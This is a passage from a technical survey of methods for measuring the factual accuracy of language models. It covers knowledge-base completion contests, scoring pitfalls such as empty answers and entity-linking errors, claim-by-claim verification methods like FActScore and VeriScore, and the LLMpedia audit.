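| Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Uruguay | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Argentina | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so it ranks the complete list with a false neighbour above the shorter list without one. Maintainers of a knowledge graph may well prefer the shorter list. Kalo and colleagues note that precision is often far more important than recall in a knowledge base. According to Veseli and colleagues, Google kept its Knowledge Vault out of production partly because it fell short of 99% accuracy. Reports of F1 should therefore include precision and recall too.

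Sometimes the right answer is that there are no objects. Mauritius is an island and has no land borders, a living person has no city of death, and a private company isn't on any stock exchange. The formulas then divide by zero, so the contest has special rules:

| Correct objects | Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Empty list | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None | Any object | 0 | 1 | 0 |
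| One or more | Empty list | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under these rules, a system can get perfect precision without giving any answers. In the example results that LM-KBC (2024) published with its data, BERT returned an empty list for each of the 100 television series when asked for the number of episodes, which gave it a precision of 1.000 and an F1 of 0.

F1 also depends on the share of subjects that have no object. Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues (2025) report in *LM-KBC 2025* that the organisers' simple system had a recall of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.08 on cities of death. It seems to have named a city for almost everyone. Recall is automatically 1 for people with no city of death, so these scores imply that about 57 of the 100 people in the test had none. A program that always returned an empty list would have scored about 0.57, slightly more than the best team's 0.56. Evaluators should calculate this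 program's score for every relation that allows an empty answer.

### The AKBC Shared Task 2026

The contest continued in 2026 as a shared task of the workshop on Automated Knowledge Base Construction. The rules (AKBC, 2026) limit the models in each system to a combined 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. Teams may use only models that anyone can download, and they may not search the web, consult a knowledge graph or train the models further. The results are therefore a poor guide to the largest commercial models.

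The scoring program works on names and doesn't require identifiers. It converts text to lower case, removes accents and punctuation, and accepts any alias listed for the correct object. It then uses maximum bipartite matching, which pairs the model's names with the correct objects to get as many matches as possible, using each name and object at most once. If a model lists both "NYSE" and "New York Stock Exchange", only one of them can match the exchange, and the other counts as a false object.

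For areas and seating capacities, the program accepts any number within 5% of the correct one. Wembley Stadium has a capacity of 90,000, so the program accepts any answer from 85,500 to 94,500.

The program calculates an F1 for each record (one subject with one relation). The overall score, macro-F1, is the mean over all records, so a relation with few records has little influence on it. The test includes only ten awards, about 2% of the records, although a single award can have hundreds of winners.

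Two programs can give the same system different scores even when the scoring rules are published. In *Discrepancy in metrics between local and leaderboard*, Bui (2026) reported that a system scored 0.559 on his computer and 0.5509 on the contest's website. For venue capacity, its precision was 0.25 on his computer and 0.34 on the website. The organisers corrected the website the next day. Unless published systems were all scored with the same program, differences of about a point between them may come from the scoring programs.

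### REAP: one model, six ways of asking

*REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes an entry built on Mistral-Small-24B, a model with 24 billion parameters. The model first recalls the facts in free text, following instructions written for each relation. The system then turns that text into a list, using simple rules for about 80% of the records and the model for the rest.

The instructions for each type of question resemble the steps a careful person would take. For land borders, the model considers the east, west, south and north of the country in turn. For awards, it answers six queries: one general, four for different periods and one for less prominent or non-Western winners. For stock exchanges, it first checks whether the company is private, a nonprofit or a subsidiary without its own listing, and returns an empty list if so. For the city where someone died, it checks whether the person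 is still alive and which of several people with the same name the question is about.

REAP scored a macro-F1 of 0.62 on the test records, against 0.30 for the organisers' baseline. The table compares REAP's score on each relation with the best score from any team in 2025, when every team had to use Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Relation | REAP, 2026 | Best team, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
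| Countries sharing a land border | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Area | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Stock exchange | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| City of death | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Award winners | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Venue capacity | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The two columns are only roughly comparable. REAP used a larger model, and part of the improvement may come from a better answer key, because in 2026 the organisers added aliases and corrected the units of some areas. If the share of people with no city of death was similar in both years, REAP did no better on that relation than a program that always returns an empty list.

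The spread from 0.95 to 0.23 matters more than the average. A country has a few well-known neighbours, whereas a question about a small stadium requires a specific number. Bui and colleagues found that the model often confused venues with larger, similarly named ones in the same city, and that even small numerical errors exceeded the 5% tolerance. If the six relations counted equally, the overall score would be 0.60, but the same system could score well below 0.5 on a test with more stadiums and fewer countries.

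The baseline used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, so the gap between 0.30 and 0.62 does not measure the value of the method. For that, the researchers removed parts of REAP and ran it again on a separate set of validation records:

| Version | Macro-F1 | Relations that lost most |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.65 | |
| Questions not split into parts | 0.59 | Awards, from 0.25 to 0.00 |
| No check for an empty answer | 0.57 | Stock exchanges, from 0.76 to 0.57; cities of death, from 0.50 to 0.36 |
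| Direct question, no reasoning | 0.43 | Land borders, from 0.98 to 0.27; area, from 0.82 to 0.55 |

The drop in the score on land borders shows how much a result can depend on how the question is asked. The model clearly has the facts, since it scored 0.98 when it worked through the four directions, but an evaluator who used only the direct question would have concluded that it had learned very little geography. Bui and colleagues attribute the higher score to step-by-step reasoning. However, the direct question also made the model recall and format the facts at once, which may have lowered its score, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects.

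Google's Gemma-2-9B and Mistral scored about the same when asked directly (0.42 and 0.43), but with the full method they reached 0.51 and 0.65. A low score on a single-fact test can therefore reflect a poor prompt, and two models with the same score may know different amounts. Overall scores varied by only about 0.005 between repeated runs of REAP, but the award scores are less certain because each set contains only ten awards.

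### Popular and obscure subjects

Models answer questions about well-known subjects more accurately, a pattern known as the popularity effect. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and found that models did well on popular subjects but poorly on obscure ones. Making the models larger improved accuracy mainly on popular subjects. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun et al., 2023) sorted questions into popular, middling and obscure groups and found that accuracy fell with popularity.

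The models in those studies are now outdated, but Bui and colleagues still named rare subjects as a main weakness of their system in 2026. They also reported that Mistral did better than the smaller Gemma on small islands, club stadiums and minor awards, so size can help with obscure subjects too.

For the 2025 contest, Kalo and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of popular and obscure subjects for each relation. Wikidata as a whole has a larger share of obscure entities, so models would probably score lower at completing it than they did in the contest.

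### Scoring "I don't know"

In the AKBC task, a model that leaves a field empty when an object exists gets an F1 of 0, the same as for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore can't lower the score unless the correct list is empty. REAP returns an empty list both when it concludes that no object exists and when it lacks the evidence to name one, and the score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Tests made of short questions usually treat declining to answer as a separate outcome. OpenAI's SimpleQA, for example, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while model B answers 60, gets 50 right and declines the other 40.

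| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Correct, out of questions attempted | 60% | 83% |
| Harmonic mean of these two rates | 60% | 62.5% |
| Correct answers minus wrong ones | 20 | 40 |

Model A looks better if only correct answers count, but it makes four times as many false statements as model B. The harmonic mean, which SimpleQA uses as its single score, puts model B slightly ahead. Subtracting a point for each error gives model B a clear lead. Which score is best depends on how much harm an error does. If the answers go straight into a database, the number of wrong ones matters most, and a published accuracy figure is of little use without the number of questions the model declined.

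Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested 16 widely used models on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of this test. Their figures imply that the models answered about 15% of the questions correctly on average. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and it differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 78 percentage points. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so 15% is not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary facts about well-known entities.

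### Judging a statement instead of producing one

An evaluator can show the model a complete statement and ask whether it is true, instead of asking for an object. Such questions are easy to generate and score in large numbers. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, using a version of DBpedia with 16.9 million triples about 4.9 million entities.

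GPT-4 wrote a sentence template for each of the 633 relations, and people checked the templates. These turned triples into questions such as "Is the statement 'Barack Obama was born in Hawaii' true or false?" A model could also answer that it didn't know. A model that always answered "true" would get every real triple right, so the test also included false statements, made by replacing an entity or relation with a random one.

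Asking a model about every triple would have taken too long, so the researchers asked each model about 2,000 real triples and 2,000 false ones, three times each, and kept the majority answer. They then trained a small classifier to predict the model's answers from its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing a statement, and used those predictions for the rest of DBpedia. To save more computing time, they used the hidden states of the smallest model in each family, so the predictions for LLaMA-2-70B are based on the hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B.

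The test has three scores. "Correct" requires the right verdict, "truthful" also accepts "I don't know", and "informative" accepts anything except "I don't know".

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.965 | 0.550 | 0.516 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.056 | 0.867 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.206 | 0.657 | 0.056 |

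LLaMA-2-70B is the most truthful model in the table because it answered "I don't know" to 3,536 of the 4,000 sample questions about DBpedia. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at recognizing what they don't know, but a rate this high may just be a response to the wording of the prompt.

For each real triple, the scoring formula gives credit for the right verdict and subtracts the share of the triple's false versions that the model labeled true. A model that labels every statement true scores 0, even though it is correct on half of a balanced set. Gemma's low scores therefore don't mean that over 90% of its verdicts were wrong.

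The figure of 0.959 for LLaMA-2-13B also needs caution, because the paper describes the classifier's labels in two ways. In one passage, "true" means that the model answered correctly. If the published counts use that definition, LLaMA-2-13B answered only 2,100 of the 4,000 sample questions correctly, which is close to guessing and hard to reconcile with 0.959. Elsewhere, the labels are the model's own "yes" and "no" answers, in which case the counts don't measure its accuracy.

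Even a sound result from this test would be weak evidence of how well a model writes descriptions. The statement already contains the object, so the model only has to recognise it, and a guess has an even chance of being right. Many random replacements are also so absurd that a model can reject the statement without knowing anything about Obama, such as when a pop song replaces Hawaii. Liu and colleagues' example of a false birthplace, Chicago, is much harder to reject than most random draws because Obama lived there for years.

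A stricter test would use only plausible alternatives, for example by replacing Vannevar Bush's birthplace, Everett, with Chelsea. Passing would still show only that a model can choose between two towns. To write that Bush was born in Everett, the model must produce the name without being given options, and it could wrongly name any other town.

### False errors from entity linking

When a model produces a name, the evaluator has to match it to the right entity, and a wrong match can make a true statement look false. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In the study, GPT-4.1 generated facts about William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. A program looked up each name with Wikidata's search function and checked whether Wikidata contained the fact.

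The program confirmed 36 of 76 facts, or 47%. It marked 26 as contradicted, but when the researchers checked these by hand, 24 were true and the program had linked a name to the wrong entity. For example, a search for "Hamlet" returned the 1948 film, so the program marked Shakespeare's authorship of the play as contradicted. Another 13 facts were not in Wikidata, and one used a relation that the program couldn't check.

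Garrido-Merchán and Puente conclude that the facts agree with Wikidata more than 95% of the time once linking succeeds. Their figure is 96.8%, or 60 out of 62. It counts the 24 wrongly linked facts as correct and leaves out the 14 that Wikidata did not settle. Other ways of treating the same 76 facts give quite different results:

| Treatment | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Program's verdicts unchanged | 36/76 | 47.4% |
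| Linking errors corrected, undecided facts dropped | 60/62 | 96.8% |
| Linking errors and undecided facts both dropped | 36/38 | 94.7% |
| Linking errors corrected, undecided facts kept | 60/76 | 78.9% |

In the terms used for claims, 78.9% is the supported share and 96.8% is the precision on decided claims. The true accuracy lies between 78.9%, if all 14 undecided facts are false, and 97.4%, if all are true. It is probably near the top of that range for these subjects. None of the nine statements about who influenced whom had a match in Wikidata, which has thin coverage of influence.

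The researchers also checked 250 randomly chosen lines of output on 25 other subjects by hand, and found 99.6% of them correct for GPT-4.1 and 99.2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. All the subjects were famous, including Plato and the First World War, and some lines were hardly facts, such as one declaring that something is a concept, so these results are close to the best case.

Dropping facts that can't be linked is much riskier with obscure subjects. Their names are harder to link, and models make more errors about them, so the dropped facts are likely to be less accurate than the rest. An invented person or company has no entry to link to, so if the evaluator drops every unlinked fact, a model can invent entities without affecting its score. The problem would be severe in a generated knowledge base like GPTKB, since so many of its entities are missing from Wikidata.

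It is better to keep the unlinked facts in the total, report the lowest and highest possible accuracy, and narrow that range by checking a random sample of the unlinked facts by hand. The evaluator can also count linking failures separately for each relation. In Garrido-Merchán and Puente's rough breakdown, the program confirmed 20 of 21 birth and death years but only 9 of 18 authorship statements. To confirm authorship, the program has to link both the work and the writer, whereas a year is just a number.

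Matching names without identifiers avoids some of these failures but can accept wrong answers. A program that compares only names will accept "Athens" for both the capital of Greece and the city in Ohio. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an even looser rule that accepts an answer if either name contains the other, so "York" would pass for "New York". Requiring the model to supply the identifiers does not solve this. In the 2023 contest, Kalo and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 had an F1 of 6% when it gave Wikidata identifiers directly, compared with 22% when it gave names that Wikidata's search then linked to identifiers.

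### Stable and unstable answers

To measure how far answers to short questions vary with repetition and rewording, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, wrote 20 versions of each question and collected 100 answers from each of nine open models. They used statistical tests to sort the results into five groups:

- consistently correct
- divided between several answers, including the correct one
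- divided between several wrong answers
- consistently wrong
- no preference, where the model guesses evenly or mostly fails to give a valid answer

The distribution of a model's answers contains more information than a single measure of uncertainty. Suppose a model splits its answers 45%, 45% and 10% on one question and 60%, 20% and 20% on another. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is about 1.37 bits for both, but the model has a clear favourite only on the second question.

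In most cases, the models gave one consistent answer, right or wrong, and larger models were more often consistently correct. When the answers were divided, the correct one was usually among them. But the questions offered three options, so the answers could vary much less than answers to an open question about a birthplace.

Another way to test stability is to add an irrelevant sentence to the question, which should not change a well-founded answer. Wu and colleagues asked "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?", then asked it again after a remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They collected 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, and measured how much the answers shifted.

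Stable answers were more often right. On SimpleQA Verified, a randomly chosen correct answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 79% when the researchers repeated the question and 77% when they reworded it. Rewording may do worse because a paraphrase can change the question's meaning.

But a stable answer to a hard question is still likely to be false. When Wu and colleagues ranked the SimpleQA answers by stability, the average precision was 39%, much better than the roughly 15% expected from random selection, but most of the answers were still wrong. They also found questions on which models gave the same wrong answer whatever sentence was added. Agreement between repeated answers can therefore help an evaluator decide which facts to check first, but it can't replace the reference.

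Adding misleading text can also turn a model's correct answers into wrong ones. Xu and colleagues selected 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when told that other AI agents agreed on Palis.

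This experiment measures resistance to false information, so the drop doesn't show that the model lacked the facts. The drop still matters to anyone who gives a model documents to read before it writes.

Models lost less accuracy under misleading input when they also knew related facts. Xu and colleagues asked about eight related facts per question on average, then compared the 35% of questions where the model did best on the related facts with the 35% where it did worst. In a milder version of the test, with a single misleading input, Qwen3-30B lost 17.6% of its accuracy on the first group and 28.8% on the second. An evaluator who wants to know whether a correct birthplace is more than an isolated memory can also ask about the person's parents, schools and early career.

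## Checking a written description claim by claim

A written description has no reference answer to compare it with, so the evaluator has to split it into claims, look for evidence on each one and judge whether the evidence supports it. Researchers call this procedure decompose, retrieve and verify.

### The three steps

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual form of this procedure in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for short biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia articles. A language model divided each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the result. Other annotators looked up each fact in the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported or not supported. A biography's score is the share of its facts that are supported, and a model's score is the average over the biographies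 it agreed to write.

Sentences are too large a unit for checking a description. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. But checking each fact separately assumes that every fact is clearly either supported or unsupported, that all facts matter equally, and that the reference does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, makes the same assumptions.

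Later methods changed how the text is split. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, took FActScore's splitting instructions and added two steps. It rewrites vague references, so that "his film" becomes the name of the film, and drops claims irrelevant to the question. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE's splitting still produced opinions ("I am 1000% better") and trivia ("3.2 is a number"). Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which excludes opinions, advice and fiction. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the times, places and other details needed to identify it. The model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, so it can replace pronouns with names. Three annotators compared the two methods' lists and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, Song and colleagues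 had left out SAFE's relevance check to save money, and that check might have removed some of the trivia.

The methods also differ in where they look for evidence. FActScore uses Wikipedia, while SAFE and VeriScore use Google Search. VeriScore sends each claim to Google as a query and gives the judge the titles and short extracts of up to ten results. This works well for encyclopedic statements that some page repeats almost word for word, but badly for claims that need inference. For example, when the claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, no extract mentioned both the tigers and the period.

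For well-documented topics, the choice between Google and Wikipedia may matter little. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google Search with a search of Wikipedia. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The two versions therefore rank responses similarly, but one could still consistently find more support than the other.

In the last step, the judge assigns a verdict. Song and colleagues define three: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. A claim is supported only if the evidence supports every part of it. When people applied these definitions to 320 claims, they marked 176 as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, and language models did worse with three labels than with two, VeriScore merges the last two classes into "unsupported". For these claims, the merged label would hide the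 fact that the evidence contradicted under 3% of them, and show only that 45% lacked support.

Checking claims one at a time is slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, count about 60 calls to models and search engines for a typical response of 14 sentences: 14 to extract claims, 23 to search and 23 to reach verdicts. They trained a small model to read the whole response, with search results for each sentence, and list the claims and verdicts in one pass. This cut the average time from about 104 seconds to 23.

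VeriFastScore's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.94 across 12 language models and at 0.80 across individual responses. The two agreed less on individual claims. VeriFastScore gave the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different one on 18%, and missed 15%. It is therefore better suited to ranking models than to finding the false statements in a particular article.

| Method | Claims checked | Evidence | Verdicts in the score |
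|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | Every atomic fact | Wikipedia | Two |
| SAFE (2024) | Facts relevant to the question | Google Search | Two |
| VeriScore (2024) | Verifiable claims | Google Search, once per claim | Two |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | Verifiable claims | Google Search, once per sentence | Two |
| LLMpedia (2026) | Up to ten verifiable claims per article | Wikipedia or selected web pages, found by subject name | Three |

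The early scores are now only of historical interest. In 2023, InstructGPT scored 42.5% on FActScore, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Annotators did not check facts they marked as irrelevant to the person, but the published percentages show that these facts were still counted in the total. Without them, ChatGPT would have scored about 65% and PerplexityAI about 85%.

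SAFE and VeriScore report F1@K, which combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, counted up to a target of K. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on SAFE's test at K = 64 but 66.4 at K = 178. GPT-4o had the highest average in VeriScore's first comparison, 66.5, but its scores varied by task, with 86.7 on SAFE's questions and 56.7 on biographies. VeriScore is still used with newer judges, such as GPT-5 in *Only Say What You Know* (2026).

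### Two scores and the range between them

With three verdicts, an evaluator can calculate two different percentages. Let S, R and U be the numbers of supported, refuted and unverifiable claims:

- Supported share = S ÷ (S + R + U)
- Precision on decided claims = S ÷ (S + R)

Suppose a model writes this description:

> Vannevar Bush was an American engineer, born in Chelsea, Massachusetts. He studied at Tufts College and developed the differential analyzer. He headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. His 1945 essay "As We May Think", which he had drafted before the war, described the memex. He received the National Medal of Science and the Enrico Fermi Award.

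The evaluator divides the description of Bush into ten claims and checks them against an encyclopedia article. The article gives Everett as his birthplace and does not mention an early draft or the Fermi Award.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Bush was an American engineer | Supported |
| Bush was born in Chelsea | Refuted |
| Bush studied at Tufts College | Supported |
| Bush developed the differential analyzer | Supported |
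| Bush headed the Office during the Second World War | Supported |
| Bush published "As We May Think" in 1945 | Supported |
| Bush drafted the essay before the war | Unverifiable |
| The essay described the memex | Supported |
| Bush received the National Medal of Science | Supported |
| Bush received the Enrico Fermi Award | Unverifiable |

The supported share is 7/10, or 70%, and the precision on decided claims is 7/8, or 87.5%. If the verdicts are right, the description's true accuracy is between 70% (if both unverifiable claims are false) and 90% (if both are true).

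The precision figure is an estimate within that range, and it depends on an assumption. If q is the share of unverifiable claims that are true, then:

Accuracy = (S + q × U) ÷ (S + R + U)

For the Bush description, this gives 87.5% only when q is also 87.5%. Anyone who quotes precision as the accuracy of a text therefore assumes that the unverifiable claims are true as often as the claims that could be checked. This assumption is usually too generous, because claims are often unverifiable when few people have written about the subject, which is also when models tend to get them wrong.

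The 320 claims that Song and colleagues' annotators checked have a supported share of 55% and a precision of 95%, but their true accuracy could be anywhere from 55% to 97%. If one study reported only the supported share and another only the precision, they would appear to disagree widely about the same text.

### LLMpedia: a million articles from memory

The largest closed-book test of this kind is LLMpedia, the encyclopedia that Saeed and Razniewski had three models write from memory in early 2026. Each run started with an article about Vannevar Bush and grew along the links in the articles:

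1. The model plans the section headings for a subject, then writes the article and marks names that could have articles of their own.
2. A program removes names that already have an article. The model then rejects those that don't deserve one, such as "engineer", and merges different names for the same thing, such as "USA" and "United States".
3. The remaining names join a queue, and the model writes about each in turn.

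GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote about a million articles in this way. Some were six links away from Bush. A DeepSeek-V3 model and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 120,000 each. GPT-5-mini's articles contained 70 million links, but only about one in 66 led to a subject that wasn't already in the encyclopedia.

Checking every article would have cost too much, so the public audit covers 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. A language model extracted up to ten claims from each article, leaving out opinions and vague statements. The program then searched for evidence using only the subject's name. It used the subject's Wikipedia article if there was one. Otherwise, it searched the web, excluding Wikipedia and Wikidata, and accepted only pages from sites above a set quality score. The researchers had scored 133 sites by hand, including Britannica, government agencies and major newspapers.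 The program also accepted unlisted addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .org.

The judge, GPT-4.1-nano, agreed with human checkers on most of the verdicts they reviewed. Its instructions allowed it to mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contradicted the claim. If the judge's explanation showed that the evidence just didn't address the claim, the program changed the verdict to unverifiable.

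For a random sample of 1,000 articles by GPT-5-mini, Wikipedia covered 567 subjects, or 56.7%. In the articles on those subjects, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were unverifiable. The supported share fell with distance from the starting article:

| Links from Bush | Subjects in Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 97.9% |
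| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 56% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 96.5% |
| Random sample | 57% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 97.1% |

The first row is based on only ten articles, and each of the other distances on 100 to 200. Saeed and Razniewski link the fall in the share of supported claims to Wikipedia's shrinking coverage. But they calculated the shares only for subjects that have a Wikipedia article, so missing articles can't be the direct cause. More likely, the articles on distant subjects are shorter, so fewer claims can be checked against them, or the model makes up more about those subjects.

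Of the 433 sampled subjects without a Wikipedia article, 311 had usable web evidence, which supported 57.6% of the claims about them. If we count all claims about the other 122 as unverifiable, and assume each article contributes the same number of claims, the evidence supports about 57% of the claims in the whole random sample. That is a better summary of the encyclopedia than 68.4%, which leaves out the subjects that are hardest to check.

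Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap is hard to interpret because every MMLU question has a known answer, so none of the model's answers can be unverifiable. In that respect, MMLU accuracy is closer to LLMpedia's precision, which is also above 90%.

Ten claims are also a small part of an article. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT wrote about 35 facts in 155 words. GPT-5-mini's LLMpedia articles averaged 885 words in the comparison of the three models, so at the same density an average one would contain about 200 facts. The extracting model also chooses the ten claims, so they are not a random sample. Min and colleagues found that facts became less accurate towards the end of a text, so the scores will be too high if the model favours the opening lines. An evaluator could avoid this by extracting all the claims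 and drawing ten at random.

#### Why the precision is 97.1% and not 98.3%

The shares for the random sample seem to imply a precision of 68.4 ÷ (68.4 + 1.2), or 98.3%, but the reported figure is 97.1%. The difference comes from averaging. LLMpedia's precision is calculated for each article and then averaged over the articles, so an article with two decided claims counts as much as one with ten. A small example shows the effect:

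| | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 9 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Article B | 1 | 1 | 8 | 50% |
| All claims together | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90.9% |

The two articles' precisions average 75%, well below the 90.9% for all the claims together. Article B's one refuted claim lowers the average this much because the evidence supported or refuted only one other claim in that article.

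LLMpedia's results fit this explanation. One link from Bush, where the evidence was enough to decide nearly every claim, the two calculations agree at 97.9%. Six links away, where it was enough to decide little more than half, the pooled precision calculated from the shares is 98.2%, but the average over articles is 96.5%. Both methods are legitimate, but the average over articles describes a typical article, while the pooled figure describes a typical decided claim. An evaluator who averages over articles should also report how articles with no decided claims were handled, since their precision is undefined.

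#### Three models on the same subjects

Although all three runs started from Bush, only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias. The audit therefore made two comparisons, each with 1,000 subjects per model. One used subjects that all three models had written about, and the other used a separate sample from each model's encyclopedia of about 120,000 articles.

| Model | Supported, shared subjects | Supported, own subjects | Precision, shared subjects | Precision, own subjects |
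|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 78.6% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 77.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.1% | 64.5% | 95.2% | 94.1% |

Wikipedia covered 94% of the shared subjects, compared with 71% to 72% of the separate samples. The models rank in the same order in every column. However, the choice of subjects changes the supported share by up to 15 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models on shared subjects.

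In this audit, the share of GPT-5-mini's claims that were supported was 88.6% on shared subjects, 78.6% in its encyclopedia at 120,000 articles, and 68.4% at a million articles. More of its subjects were obscure the longer it continued, but the model itself did not get worse.

#### The persona test

Saeed and Razniewski also tested whether a political viewpoint affects accuracy. They had each model write small encyclopedias about ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia. For each topic, they told the model to write as a left-leaning, conservative or scientifically neutral writer. A program then counted words from fixed lists, such as "exploitation" and "plunder".

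The viewpoint changed the wording. On Dutch colonization, the left-leaning articles used 5.6 more words per 1,000 from the list of terms critical of colonial rule than the conservative articles did. In GPT-5-mini's articles on the Malay people, the program found 13 words from the left-leaning list in the left-leaning version and two in the neutral one. For the same model and topic, precision differed by at most 3.6 points between viewpoints.

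Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a persona changes what an article emphasizes but not how often it is right. The precision figures support this only for claims that the evidence could confirm or refute. In DeepSeek's articles on Babylon, 20% of claims were unverifiable under the conservative persona and 34% under the neutral one. The model also wrote about different subjects under each persona, which may explain some of that difference. A full test would also compare the share of all claims that were supported, using the same subjects for each persona.

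### Knowledge or invention?

Nearly a third of GPT-5-mini's claims about subjects in Wikipedia could be obscure facts that the evidence doesn't reach or plausible inventions. The formula for accuracy shows how much depends on the answer:

| Share of unverifiable claims that are true | Accuracy of all claims |
|---|---|
| 0% | 68% |
| 25% | 76% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 75% | 91% |
| 100% | 99% |

Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that the evidence cannot distinguish between the two, but they often favour the first reading. The refuted share stays at or below 2% at every distance from the starting article, while the unverifiable share rises from 4% to 43%. They reason that if the model were making up more and more, the evidence should contradict it more often.

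In one example, the judge checked ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics against Wikipedia, which supported four and left six undecided. When the judge used web pages instead, five of those six were supported, so the model had stated facts that Wikipedia did not mention.

A low share of refuted claims is weak evidence that a model knows a subject, because invented claims tend to end up unverifiable. Obscure subjects tend to have shorter articles, which can contradict fewer invented claims, so a model could invent more about these subjects without raising the share of refuted claims.

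The comparison on shared subjects is more informative. LLMpedia's evidence search uses only the subject's name, so articles by different models on the same subject are checked against the same evidence. The supported share was 88.6% for GPT-5-mini and 79.1% for Llama, a gap that limits in the evidence alone can't explain. Llama's articles contained either more obscure facts than GPT-5-mini's or more fabricated claims. Llama's lower precision makes fabrication the more likely explanation, although its articles may also have covered less central aspects of each subject.

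Another test supports the same conclusion. Allowing GPT-5-mini to reason for longer before writing raised the share of refuted claims from 4.5% to 8.2% and the share of unverifiable claims from 6.0% to 7.3%. The extra reasoning probably led to speculation, some of which was refuted and some of which could not be verified.

Min and colleagues analyzed 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI. A passage in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. The annotators judged another seven false, though no sentence contradicted them, because the article would have mentioned the fact if it were true. One of these credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her article nor the film's mentions it. LLMpedia's judge would have to label such a claim unverifiable. The sample is small and comes from an old system that used web search, so the proportions don't carry over to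 GPT-5-mini.

Both kinds of claim are almost certainly present, but no one has published their proportions. An evaluator can estimate them by drawing a random sample of unverifiable claims and searching for each by hand in books, archives and registers. With 200 claims, the margin of error for the true share would be at most about seven percentage points. For LLMpedia's random sample, that would narrow the range for overall accuracy from 30 points to about four. Some claims will remain undecided even after a long search, and the evaluator should report them separately instead of guessing. Until then, the evidence confirms 68.4% of the claims, and any higher figure depends on an assumption about the unverifiable ones.

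### Where the method fails

#### Trivial claims

Because every claim has the same weight, obvious claims can raise a model's score. Suppose the description of Bush included ten more claims, such as that he was a person, that Massachusetts is a US state, and that Tufts is a college. The supported share would rise from 70% to 85% (17/20) and the precision from 87.5% to 94.4%, even though the birthplace would still be wrong.

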